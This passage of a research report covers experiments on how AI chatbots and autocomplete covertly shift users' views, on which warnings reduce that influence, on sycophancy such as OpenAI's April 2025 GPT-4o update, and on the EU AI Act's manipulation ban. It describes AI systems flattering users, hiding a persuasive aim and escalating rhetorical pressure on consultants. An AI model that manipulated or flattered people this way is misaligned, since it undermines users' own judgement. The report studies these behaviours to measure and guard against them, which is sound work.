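In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, including some from the earlier team, published two further experiments with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 and could press tab to accept them. The suggestions were about 24 words long and always favoured the tests. A third group read a list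 of the AI's arguments before writing.

People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also had more effect than the list, so the arguments alone can't explain the shift. Even the people who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30%, ended up closer to the AI's position. They weren't randomly assigned to accept nothing, so they may have differed from the people who wrote alone to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who accepted none probably started further from the AI's position than average, and the comparison understates how far they moved.

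The second experiment recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories of those opinions. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned left or right depending on the topic. People who saw them moved towards the AI's position, while the comparison group did not move.

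Few people noticed the assistant's influence. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced." Most also rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards. Neither reduced the shift, though the researchers had expected a warning to help. It is less clear how specific the warnings were. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says people were told that the AI would be, or had been, biased. Science News compares the warning to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, which is much vaguer.

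The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. If the researchers split participants evenly between four groups (no AI, AI without a warning, AI with a warning, and AI with a debriefing) and answers had a standard deviation of about one point, they had a good chance of detecting that a warning reduced a half-point shift by 50%, but could easily have missed a 25% reduction.

### What low awareness proves

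Both sets of experiments show that people often miss an AI's attempts to influence them, but they don't show that people think they are immune. Salvi and colleagues asked people about their own shopping session but not about other shoppers, so their results can't show whether people think they are harder to influence than others.

Results from the labelled version of the shop suggest that the question about bias missed some people who noticed the promotion. Everyone in that version had read that the chatbot would promote some books, yet detection accuracy was only 35.1%. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that open advertising isn't bias. If so, some shoppers in the other versions may have noticed the sales talk and still answered "no".

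On the other hand, some of the 22.3% who reported bias in the persuading chatbot might have done so whatever it did. About 12% of search users and 10% of neutral chatbot users also reported bias, and they identified the sponsored books little better than chance. These two percentages are estimates, calculated by dividing each version's detection accuracy by the accuracy of the people who reported bias. Still, the accurate answers from those who reported bias in the persuading chatbot show that most of them had noticed something real.

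Low awareness also doesn't show whether noticing would have protected anyone. For that, an evaluator has to compare the choices of people who noticed with the choices of people who didn't. Suppose 400 people use a persuading chatbot, 100 of them notice the steering, and 240 choose a sponsored product. Here are three invented ways to get those totals:

| | Sponsored choices among the 100 who noticed | Sponsored choices among the 300 who didn't |
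|---|---|---|
| Noticing goes with less influence | 30 (30%) | 210 (70%) |
| Noticing makes no difference | 60 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| Noticing goes with more influence | 90 (90%) | 150 (50%) |

In every row, 25% notice and 60% choose a sponsored product. Salvi and colleagues' main results give only totals like these for each version of the shop, so they fit any of the three patterns.

Even the full table wouldn't prove that noticing protects people. In the 2023 writing experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant noticed its bias three times as often as those who agreed. People who disagree may also be harder to persuade for other reasons, which would make noticing look protective even if it did nothing. The evaluator should at least compare people with similar starting views. A better test is to warn a random half of participants, check that more of them notice the steering than in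 the unwarned half, and see whether the steering affects them less.

What people notice about an AI's influence may matter as much as whether they notice it, because people with only a vague suspicion may not know which advice to discount. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who correctly sensed bias were no less likely to follow the side it favoured, but those who could name that side followed it less often. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) recognised without a warning that an AI had tailored its stock advice to them, and they reported feeling more influenced. The same paper cites an experiment in which people doubted parts of an AI's argument but were still influenced by the whole.

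People may also resist manipulation without being able to say why. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), one intervention during the conversation made people less likely to comply with a manipulative chatbot, but they didn't report noticing more manipulation. The experiment had only about 30 people in each of five conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in awareness.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

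Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment is the clearest comparison of a warning that works with one that doesn't. In July 2026, 1,500 people in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot that was working for a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to persuade them with facts and to hide that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, modelled on the European Union's design, before and during the conversation. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

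Opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no label, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the instructions. The researchers ruled out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points. Almost everyone (97.8%) remembered the label, but they learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI.

A more general warning can also reduce persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking to an AI about a political issue, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In the second experiment, some also learned which position the AI would argue for. The warnings reduced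 opinion change by an estimated 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%), and naming the AI's position added no detectable benefit.

That percentage depends on how one averages the results. The warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale, while people without a warning moved by an average of 8.4. That is a reduction of roughly a quarter, though the comparison is imprecise because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The AI also usually argued against people's initial views, so some of the change was probably the normal drift from strong answers to milder ones. The warnings can't prevent that drift, so they may have reduced actual persuasion by more than either percentage.

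Telling people that an AI favours the party they oppose also makes it less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message, which included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party, reduced belief change by 28%, and a milder version by 23%. Both reduced it more than a message about general biases that AI companies try to correct.

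### Why other warnings fail

The evidence doesn't settle whether the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop worked. Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the labels, but given the published standard errors, the true change could be anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labels might therefore have removed as much as a third of the chatbot's 34-point effect, but not half. Salvi and colleagues also tested the labelled version a few weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed to the change.

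The labels raised detection accuracy by only 17 points. If they alerted an extra 17% of shoppers and made all of them completely immune to the chatbot, sponsored choices would have fallen by about 0.17 × 34 = 6 points, which is almost exactly what happened. So the labels may have protected the people they alerted but alerted too few. The results also fit another explanation, that most people understood the labels and followed the chatbot's advice anyway.

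Disclaimers about AI-written opinions also had no detectable effect, though these warned writers about how AI text could misrepresent them to readers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), people wrote a paragraph on a political issue, edited an AI's version until it reflected their opinion, and chose between the two. The AI versions made writers seem more extreme to readers, which most writers said they wouldn't want. The researchers then warned some of a new group of 669 writers about such distortions. The warnings didn't reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

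These writers may have accepted a trade-off. In the original experiment, just over half of those who preferred the AI's paragraph said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. The disclaimers were a test of whether people would reject a text they liked, not of whether its arguments would persuade them.

The table compares what people learned from each warning with what they were doing at the time:

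| What people learned | What they were doing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| That they were talking to an AI | Discussing a policy | No meaningful effect |
| The AI's position, method and hidden aim | Discussing a policy | Opinion change halved |
| That AI can have instructions to persuade | Discussing politics | Opinion change reduced by roughly a quarter to a half |
| That ChatGPT favours the other party | Discussing economics | Belief change reduced by 23% to 28% |
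| Which books had a sponsor | Choosing a book | Small drop, possibly chance |
| That writing suggestions were biased | Writing an essay | No detectable effect |
| That AI text can misrepresent its user | Approving a text | No detectable effect |

The warnings that clearly worked gave people a reason to doubt the AI's motives. That can't be sufficient, because the "Sponsored" labels did the same and didn't clearly work. The successful warnings also came before a discussion in which people could argue back. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants reported more counterarguing after reading the chatbot's instructions. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts, people who had read the strongest message wrote and argued more.

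A recommendation is harder to dispute when one hasn't read the book. The persuading chatbot praised sponsored books, and it also added caveats to the others or described them flatly. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot played down the others more. A label on the sponsored book doesn't reveal that the chatbot has undersold the alternatives. Someone writing an essay has a different problem, because the AI's suggestions can become part of their own argument. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writers may infer their opinions from what they have written, though the experiments didn't test this explanation.

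Another possibility is that warnings change what people admit more than what they think. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to manipulate them may not want to admit that it succeeded. The successful warnings mostly reduced changes in stated attitudes, while the "Sponsored" labels would have had to change what people chose. But the warnings about writing suggestions didn't reduce changes in stated attitudes, so reluctance to admit being persuaded can't explain the whole pattern.

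Timing doesn't explain well why some warnings work and others don't. Williams-Ceci wondered whether warnings need to appear alongside the biased suggestions. But the "Sponsored" labels stayed visible while people shopped and had little effect, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning came before the conversation and worked. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports three experiments. In the last, a general warning did not stop people from following an AI's wrong suggestions while they worked with it, but it did make them less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone.

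These experiments used different models, outcomes and participants, so it is only a hypothesis that warnings work better in discussions. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning people to a discussion or a shopping task, with or without a warning about motives. If the chance to argue back matters, the warning should reduce the AI's influence more in the discussion than in the shopping task.

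### Showing people that they were fooled

Warnings may also fail because of the bias blind spot, as people may believe a warning but assume it applies to others. In 2002, the psychologist Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to recognise advertisements that relied on a false authority, such as an endorsement by someone with no relevant expertise. The training worked best when students first saw that they had fallen for such an advertisement themselves. To show them this, the researchers asked how convincing they found it, then pointed out that anyone who had found it even somewhat convincing had missed the trick. Just telling students that they were vulnerable was much less effective.

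This fits the introspection illusion, because a general warning doesn't change people's sense that they weren't influenced, while their own written answer is harder for them to dismiss.

None of the experiments on AI warnings used this method. The bookshop debriefing came closest, because it showed people whether the book they had chosen was sponsored, but the researchers didn't have them shop again to see whether they had become more careful. The debriefing after the writing task told people that the AI was biased but didn't tell them that their own opinions had moved. Orchinik and Rand's results show that a warning can work without a personal demonstration. We don't yet know whether adding a demonstration would reduce the influence that remains after a warning.

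Such a demonstration is also hard to do honestly, because a comparison group doesn't show which individuals the AI influenced. With the neutral chatbot, 26.8% of shoppers chose a sponsored book. If the persuading chatbot's customers would otherwise have chosen sponsored books at the same rate, over 40% of those who picked one would have done so anyway, and it would be false to tell them that the chatbot had fooled them. A quiz gives better evidence about individuals. If someone answers correctly, then switches to a wrong answer after an AI argues for it, the evaluator can show them both answers.

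### Protection or general distrust

A warning can reduce an AI's influence by making people distrust everything it tells them. DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed their model to be truthful and to bring people closer to the consensus among economists, so the messages about political bias made people less willing to accept corrections. Among people who strongly held a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no message completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest message.

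Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But a trust rating doesn't show whether people still accept good advice. To find out, an evaluator needs to test the warning on accurate as well as misleading arguments. The quiz by Liu and colleagues, in which an AI argued for right answers on some questions and wrong ones on others, could easily include a warning. Here are invented results for people who get 70% of questions right on their own:

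| | Correct when the AI argues for the right answer | Correct when the AI argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 82% | 55% |
| Warning A | 80% | 63% |
| Warning B | 76% | 63% |

Both warnings reduce the harm of bad advice from 15 points to 7, but warning A preserves most of the benefit of good advice, while warning B halves it. An evaluator who tested only bad advice would rate the two warnings equally.

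Whether a warning helps also depends on how often the AI is right. If it argues for the right answer half the time, people answer about 69% of questions correctly without a warning, 72% with warning A and 70% with warning B. If it is right nine times in ten, they answer 79% correctly without a warning, 78% with warning A and 75% with warning B, so even the better warning slightly reduces accuracy.

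## Using user ratings and reviewers' impressions in release decisions

A developer that frequently updates a chatbot may not want to run a trial with thousands of people each time. It is cheaper to count users' thumbs-up ratings, ask them which of two answers they prefer, and have experienced staff try the new version.

User ratings and reviewers' impressions don't measure how much a model influences people. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but they may have liked it because it persuaded them or because it agreed with them. A tester who says the model seems fine formed that impression while talking to it, and testers are no better than users at telling what they would have thought otherwise. Users giving approval ratings aren't asked about persuasion, and even when people are asked to rate how persuasive messages are, they can rank them in the wrong order.

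The best evidence on this concerns *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users or agree with them too much. In most of the experiments so far, the AI argued for an assigned position. A sycophantic chatbot instead pushes people further in the direction they already lean, so they have even less reason to notice its influence.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.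 The rollback took about a day.

The trouble started in training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen without anyone wanting a flattering model:

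| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Score if ratings count for 20% | Score if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Training favours the candid answer under the first set of weights and the flattering one under the second, although users' opinions of the two answers haven't changed.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, comparing users of the new version with users of the old one, and the few who tried the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, whose informal sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some said the model felt slightly off and others worried about its tone and style, but the testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy.

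The update had good numbers, but a few people were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test had a comparison group, but OpenAI compared the two versions on ratings, preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. OpenAI had also used user ratings to help train the update, so a good score partly showed that the training had worked as designed. OpenAI could have learned more from the same test by also asking both groups about a decision they were facing or how sure they were of an opinion.

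The incident shows that users' approval can keep a developer from noticing behaviour it considers unacceptable. It doesn't show that the update changed anyone's mind, because OpenAI published no measurements of users' beliefs.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and to publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI made these commitments about a week after the release, before anyone could tell whether they would work.

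### Chatbots that people like and that change their judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured approval and influence in the same people. They first checked how common sycophancy was in 11 AI models. On requests for everyday advice and similar material, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

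Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested what such answers do. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to treat the person's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. The table gives the difference that support made, compared with criticism, on seven-point scales:

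| Measure | First reading experiment | Second reading experiment | Live conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

None of these differences is likely to be due to chance. A developer who chose between the two versions by their ratings would release the one that left people less willing to apologise. In the messages participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% also apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a supportive one.

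People also trusted the supportive chatbot more, and many called it "objective" or "fair". Such comments were about as common for the critical version, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, so asking users whether the advice was objective would not have distinguished the two versions.

Poor ratings aren't a sign of safety either. In the second reading experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply rated its quality 0.64 points lower than those who were told a person had, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the reply influenced the two groups.

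These experiments can't show how much of the difference came from flattery, because the comparison version was harsh. In the live conversations, it was told to treat the person's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may have come from criticism lowering people's confidence, not just from support raising it. Neutral replies would not have solved this, since people often read them as approval, but a group that discussed something unrelated would have helped. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the situations discussed in the live conversations, so some of the people who felt more certain may have been right.

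*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) included an unrelated conversation as a comparison. It reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some discussed gun control with a version told to validate their views, one told to challenge them, or one without special instructions. The comparison group talked about owning dogs and cats. The later experiments added other political issues and newer models, including GPT-5.

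Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the comparison group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme. The effects of both biased versions were much smaller than those in the experiments on personal disputes, perhaps because people have more settled views on gun control than on a quarrel they have just described.

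Participants preferred the validating chatbot and saw it as unbiased but saw the challenging one as highly biased, even though both had instructions to take a side. A developer who asked users to report bias would have received many complaints about the challenging chatbot, which moderated their views, and few about the validating one, which hardened them.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If this holds more generally, a developer who responds to complaints by removing the compliments could make a chatbot less popular without reducing its influence. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this, because making the reply sound warm rather than machine-like had no detectable effect on how people judged a dispute. The OpenAI testers who worried about tone may have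 noticed the most visible part of the problem but missed the more important part, the one-sided use of facts.

Flattery also made people rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. It would be worth testing whether flattery makes people think they are harder to persuade, too.

### Failing to notice how far a chatbot has moved

Agreement is more convincing when it seems to come from an independent adviser. Users may therefore be misled if they don't notice that a chatbot switched to their view only because they argued for it.

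Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 Americans and gave each of them one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some debated their topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to start from the opposite position. Others only read a statement against their view. The debaters' opinions changed by 0.87 points on a five-point scale, barely more than the readers' (0.75). GPT-4o's position changed by 1.19 points, usually towards the participant's, and by 1.48 points when it had personal information about them.

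Participants noticed the gap closing, but apparently not by how much. The researchers measured the gap on a five-point scale, where it can shrink by at most 4 points, and asked participants about it on a nine-point scale, where the answer can change by at most 8. Dividing each figure by its maximum gives a rough comparison:

| Chatbot | Measured narrowing | Narrowing that participants saw |
|---|---|---|
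| Standard | 1.77 of 4 points (44%) | 2.32 of 8 points (29%) |
| With personal information | 1.91 of 4 points (48%) | 2.92 of 8 points (36%) |

By these figures, people noticed between two-thirds and three-quarters of the change. But the comparison mixes two scales, the weakness Douglas and Sutton found in early persuasion studies. The percentages in the last column also have a margin of error of about 13 points, so people who used the chatbot with personal information may have noticed all of the change. GPT-4o itself rated its final position, although the researchers checked some of its written arguments.

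A user who sees only one conversation can't tell whether the chatbot would also have agreed with the opposite view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or whether they are getting shorter. A chatbot is likely to say yes to both. A reviewer can check for this by asking both questions. The check takes little effort and can turn a tester's feeling that a model is "off" into a result that others can verify, though it doesn't measure influence on people.

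### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Experts who question a model can face the opposite problem. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied staff at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation more strongly as consultants kept questioning it. At first it supplied more statistics and supporting information. If they pushed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport.

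Walsh reports a sample of 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. The 72 may be the subset who challenged the model, since Walsh says they tried to validate its output.

The study shows what GPT-4 wrote when questioned, but it can't show that the consultants were persuaded. The published descriptions mention no comparison group, so we can't know which brand the consultants would have chosen if the model had answered neutrally or if they had checked its figures elsewhere. The categories are also broad, since a model would supply statistics when questioned whether its analysis was sound or mistaken.

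Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that the researchers tested the 2023 version of GPT-4. If several brands were reasonable choices, GPT-4 wasn't necessarily wrong to stand by its recommendation. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but doesn't say how often.

GPT-4 maintained its position when consultants questioned its analysis, whereas GPT-4o yielded in Jiang and colleagues' debates about opinions. The difference in what was disputed may explain this, but the models and instructions also differed. A reviewer who asks a model to justify its own work is more like the consultants than the debaters. The model's answer may be worth reading, but the reviewer should check it against something the model didn't write.

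The researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat, training staff to recognise persuasive tactics and using separate AI systems to criticise the output. These suggestions are sensible, but they weren't tested in the study. Researchers could test them by giving consultants an analysis with a known error, randomly assigning them to question the model or check the source data, and counting how many in each group find the error.

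### When experts notice what ratings miss

The GPT-4o episode is also the best argument for trusting expert impressions. Some testers rightly felt uneasy about the model even though its measured results looked good, and OpenAI concluded that they had noticed a problem its other measures missed. Deciding on measured results alone would have led to the same mistake.

But this was one release, and OpenAI chose to examine it because it had gone wrong. The company's account doesn't say how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 6 of those 10 and about 18 of the other 90:

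chance of a fault if testers are uneasy = 6 / (6 + 18) = 25%

chance of a fault if they are not = 4 / (4 + 72) ≈ 5%

An update that makes reviewers uneasy is two and a half times as likely to be faulty as it was before anyone tried it. That would justify a few more days of testing, but not cancelling every such update. If reviewers felt no unease, one update in 20 would still be faulty.

The psychology also gives more reason to doubt testers when they are reassuring than when they are uneasy. Testers can observe that a model is oddly eager to please, but they can't check by introspection whether "it didn't affect me" is true. Even the uneasy testers in 2025 didn't identify what was wrong, so their impressions were only a reason to look for a fault.

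### A procedure for reviewers

The five steps below are meant to make use of experts' knowledge without relying on their insight into their own minds. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure. The table shows how much support each step has:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Record a forecast before the results arrive | Inference | Tests show that campaign professionals forecast persuasion poorly, but not that writing forecasts down leads to better decisions |
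| Decide thresholds in advance | Inference | The GPT-4o release is a single example of what can happen without them |
| Let people who have not talked to the model judge the data | Supported by analogy | In Pronin and Kugler's experiment, observers' judgements of bias followed behaviour more closely than people's judgements of themselves did |
| Measure reviewers' own views under random assignment | Tested on the public, not on reviewers | Trials of AI persuasion use the same method |
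| Score past forecasts | Inference | Scoring shows who was accurate, but nobody has shown that it improves release decisions |

Before the results arrive, each reviewer should independently write down how large an effect they expect and how likely it is to exceed the threshold. Reviewers comparing two versions should also predict which will have more influence, because this is a separate skill from estimating the size of an effect. A reviewer who sees the result first may believe they expected it all along, much as participants in persuasion experiments misremember their earlier views.

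**Teams should set thresholds in advance.** A threshold should specify the outcome, the comparison group, the largest acceptable effect and what happens if the result is imprecise. Suppose a team doesn't want an update to raise users' certainty by more than 3 points compared with the current version. A trial finds a rise of 2 points, with a 95% interval from −1 to 5. The team can release the update if its rule is to release unless the trial shows harm, but it needs a larger trial if it must first rule out a rise above 3 points. A team that chooses between these rules after seeing enthusiastic user ratings will be tempted to pick the first.

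The team should also decide beforehand what it will do if testers are uneasy. For example, two independent concerns could trigger a fixed period of extra testing. OpenAI had to decide how to respond to testers' unease after it had already seen positive ratings.

**People who have not talked to the model should judge the data.** The model has not already shaped their opinions, and they have no pleasant conversation with it to remember. They should see the measured results before any transcripts, because reading can also persuade people, as GPT-4o's short messages did in Hackenburg and colleagues' trials. Hiding which version is new would also help.

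People who haven't used a model may miss things that testers notice, so the testers should give them a written list of concerns, with examples. The testers can then contribute evidence without also deciding how much it matters.

**Measure reviewers' own views.** Reviewers who want to know whether a model influences them can run a small trial on themselves. The difficulty is that there are usually few of them. With 20 reviewers, 10 of whom talk to the model, and answers with a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error is

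1.96 × 20 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 17.5 points

That is nearly three times the 6-point effect in the earlier worked example. The team can do better by using many issues. Each reviewer gives their views on 20 issues, discusses a random 10 of them with the model, and then answers all 20 questions again. That gives 200 answers with the model and 200 without it:

1.96 × 20 × √(1/200 + 1/200) ≈ 3.9 points

The true margin will be somewhat wider if some reviewers are easier to persuade than others. The result is an average for the team, so it can't show that any one reviewer is immune to persuasion. It also covers only the issues the reviewers discussed, and a model that barely changes their views on tax policy might still affect their judgement of its safety.

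A team could test whether talking to a model distorts reviewers' release recommendations by using old models whose faults are now known. All the reviewers would see the data on each model, but a random half would also question it before making their recommendation. If that half approved faulty models more often than the others did, the conversations made their judgement worse, and if they approved them less often, the conversations helped. The faults must be known in advance because a difference between the groups could otherwise mean either that the model had persuaded people or that the conversation had revealed something useful.

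**Score past forecasts.** If reviewers gave a probability that an update would exceed the threshold, the team can use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where 1 means the update exceeded the threshold and 0 means it didn't. Lower scores are better. Here are two invented reviewers:

| Update | Exceeded the threshold? | Reviewer A's forecast | Reviewer B's forecast |
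|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | No | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.055 | 0.21 |

Reviewer B was reassuring about every update and was right three times out of four. But forecasting a 25% chance of problems for every update would have scored 0.19, so B's impressions were a worse guide than knowing how often updates go wrong.

Four forecasts are far too few to judge a reviewer, and forecasting only releases doesn't add many more. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in just under a year. Reviewers can build a record faster by forecasting the result of every trial, including trials of versions that the company never releases. If their forecasts are still no more accurate than predicting the average rate every time, the team should stop using their impressions to estimate how much influence a model has, and use them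 to decide what to test next.

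## Applying the findings to safety frameworks and law

Some rules protect people only if they notice that an AI is influencing them. People can't complain about influence they haven't noticed, their consent means little if they don't know what they are agreeing to, and a label helps only if it changes how they treat what they read. The European Union's AI Act relies on complaints and labels, and its regulators use consent to help distinguish persuasion from manipulation. But the Act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if no victim notices the manipulation.

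The EU changed parts of the Act's timetable in July 2026. Most of the dates below come from *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the law firm Goodwin's guide to the changes.

| Rule | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Bans AI that manipulates people into significantly harmful decisions | In force since February 2025 |
| Article 50(1) | Makes providers tell people that they are dealing with an AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
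| Article 50(2) | Makes providers put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | Add further safety duties | Start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Commits its signatories to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |

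### The ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) is much narrower than a ban on all manipulation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
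4. The decision causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban can apply whether or not people notice that they are being influenced. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects, so a victim may miss the attempt, the effect or both. The ban also protects people who notice an attempt but can't resist it, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that users noticed. The company doesn't have to intend the manipulation, because a model can learn manipulative tactics in training. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the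 provider took suitable precautions.

The third condition is about what people would have decided otherwise, which a comparison group can show. But the Commission doesn't require a trial, or even proof that anyone's behaviour has already changed. Its test, borrowed from consumer law, is whether the technique is likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the group concerned. In consumer cases, courts and authorities judge for themselves how such a person would react, though the Commission advises them to draw on behavioural research and other data. That is good advice, since even campaign professionals are poor at predicting what will persuade people.

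Article 5's condition of significant harm excludes much of the influence that experiments have found. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission considers how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible it is, how vulnerable the victims are, and whether effects build up. The persuading chatbot in the online bookshop steered many people without their noticing, but ending up with a different free book isn't significant harm. A real shop that did this would therefore probably not break Article 5, though it might still break EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm.

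Many small losses may not count as significant harm. Suppose a shopping assistant tricks a million people into overpaying by €2 each, gaining the company €2 million. The Commission considers the number of victims when judging whether harm is significant, but it also requires the effect on each person to be significant, and a €2 loss isn't.

It is less clear whether the ban covers political persuasion. A chatbot that secretly shifts someone's view of a tax by 10 points may impair their ability to make an informed decision, but a changed opinion isn't in itself physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can add to individual harm. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover most of the political effects measured so far, even if the chatbot had hidden its aim.

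The ban also does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as being open about its aims, giving accurate information and respecting people's ability to decide for themselves. A chatbot that persuades people with a stream of claims, many of them false, is a borderline case. The Commission may excuse accidental errors if the provider warned users and took precautions, but it is less lenient in sensitive areas such as health and elections.

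### Where complaints, consent and disclosure fail

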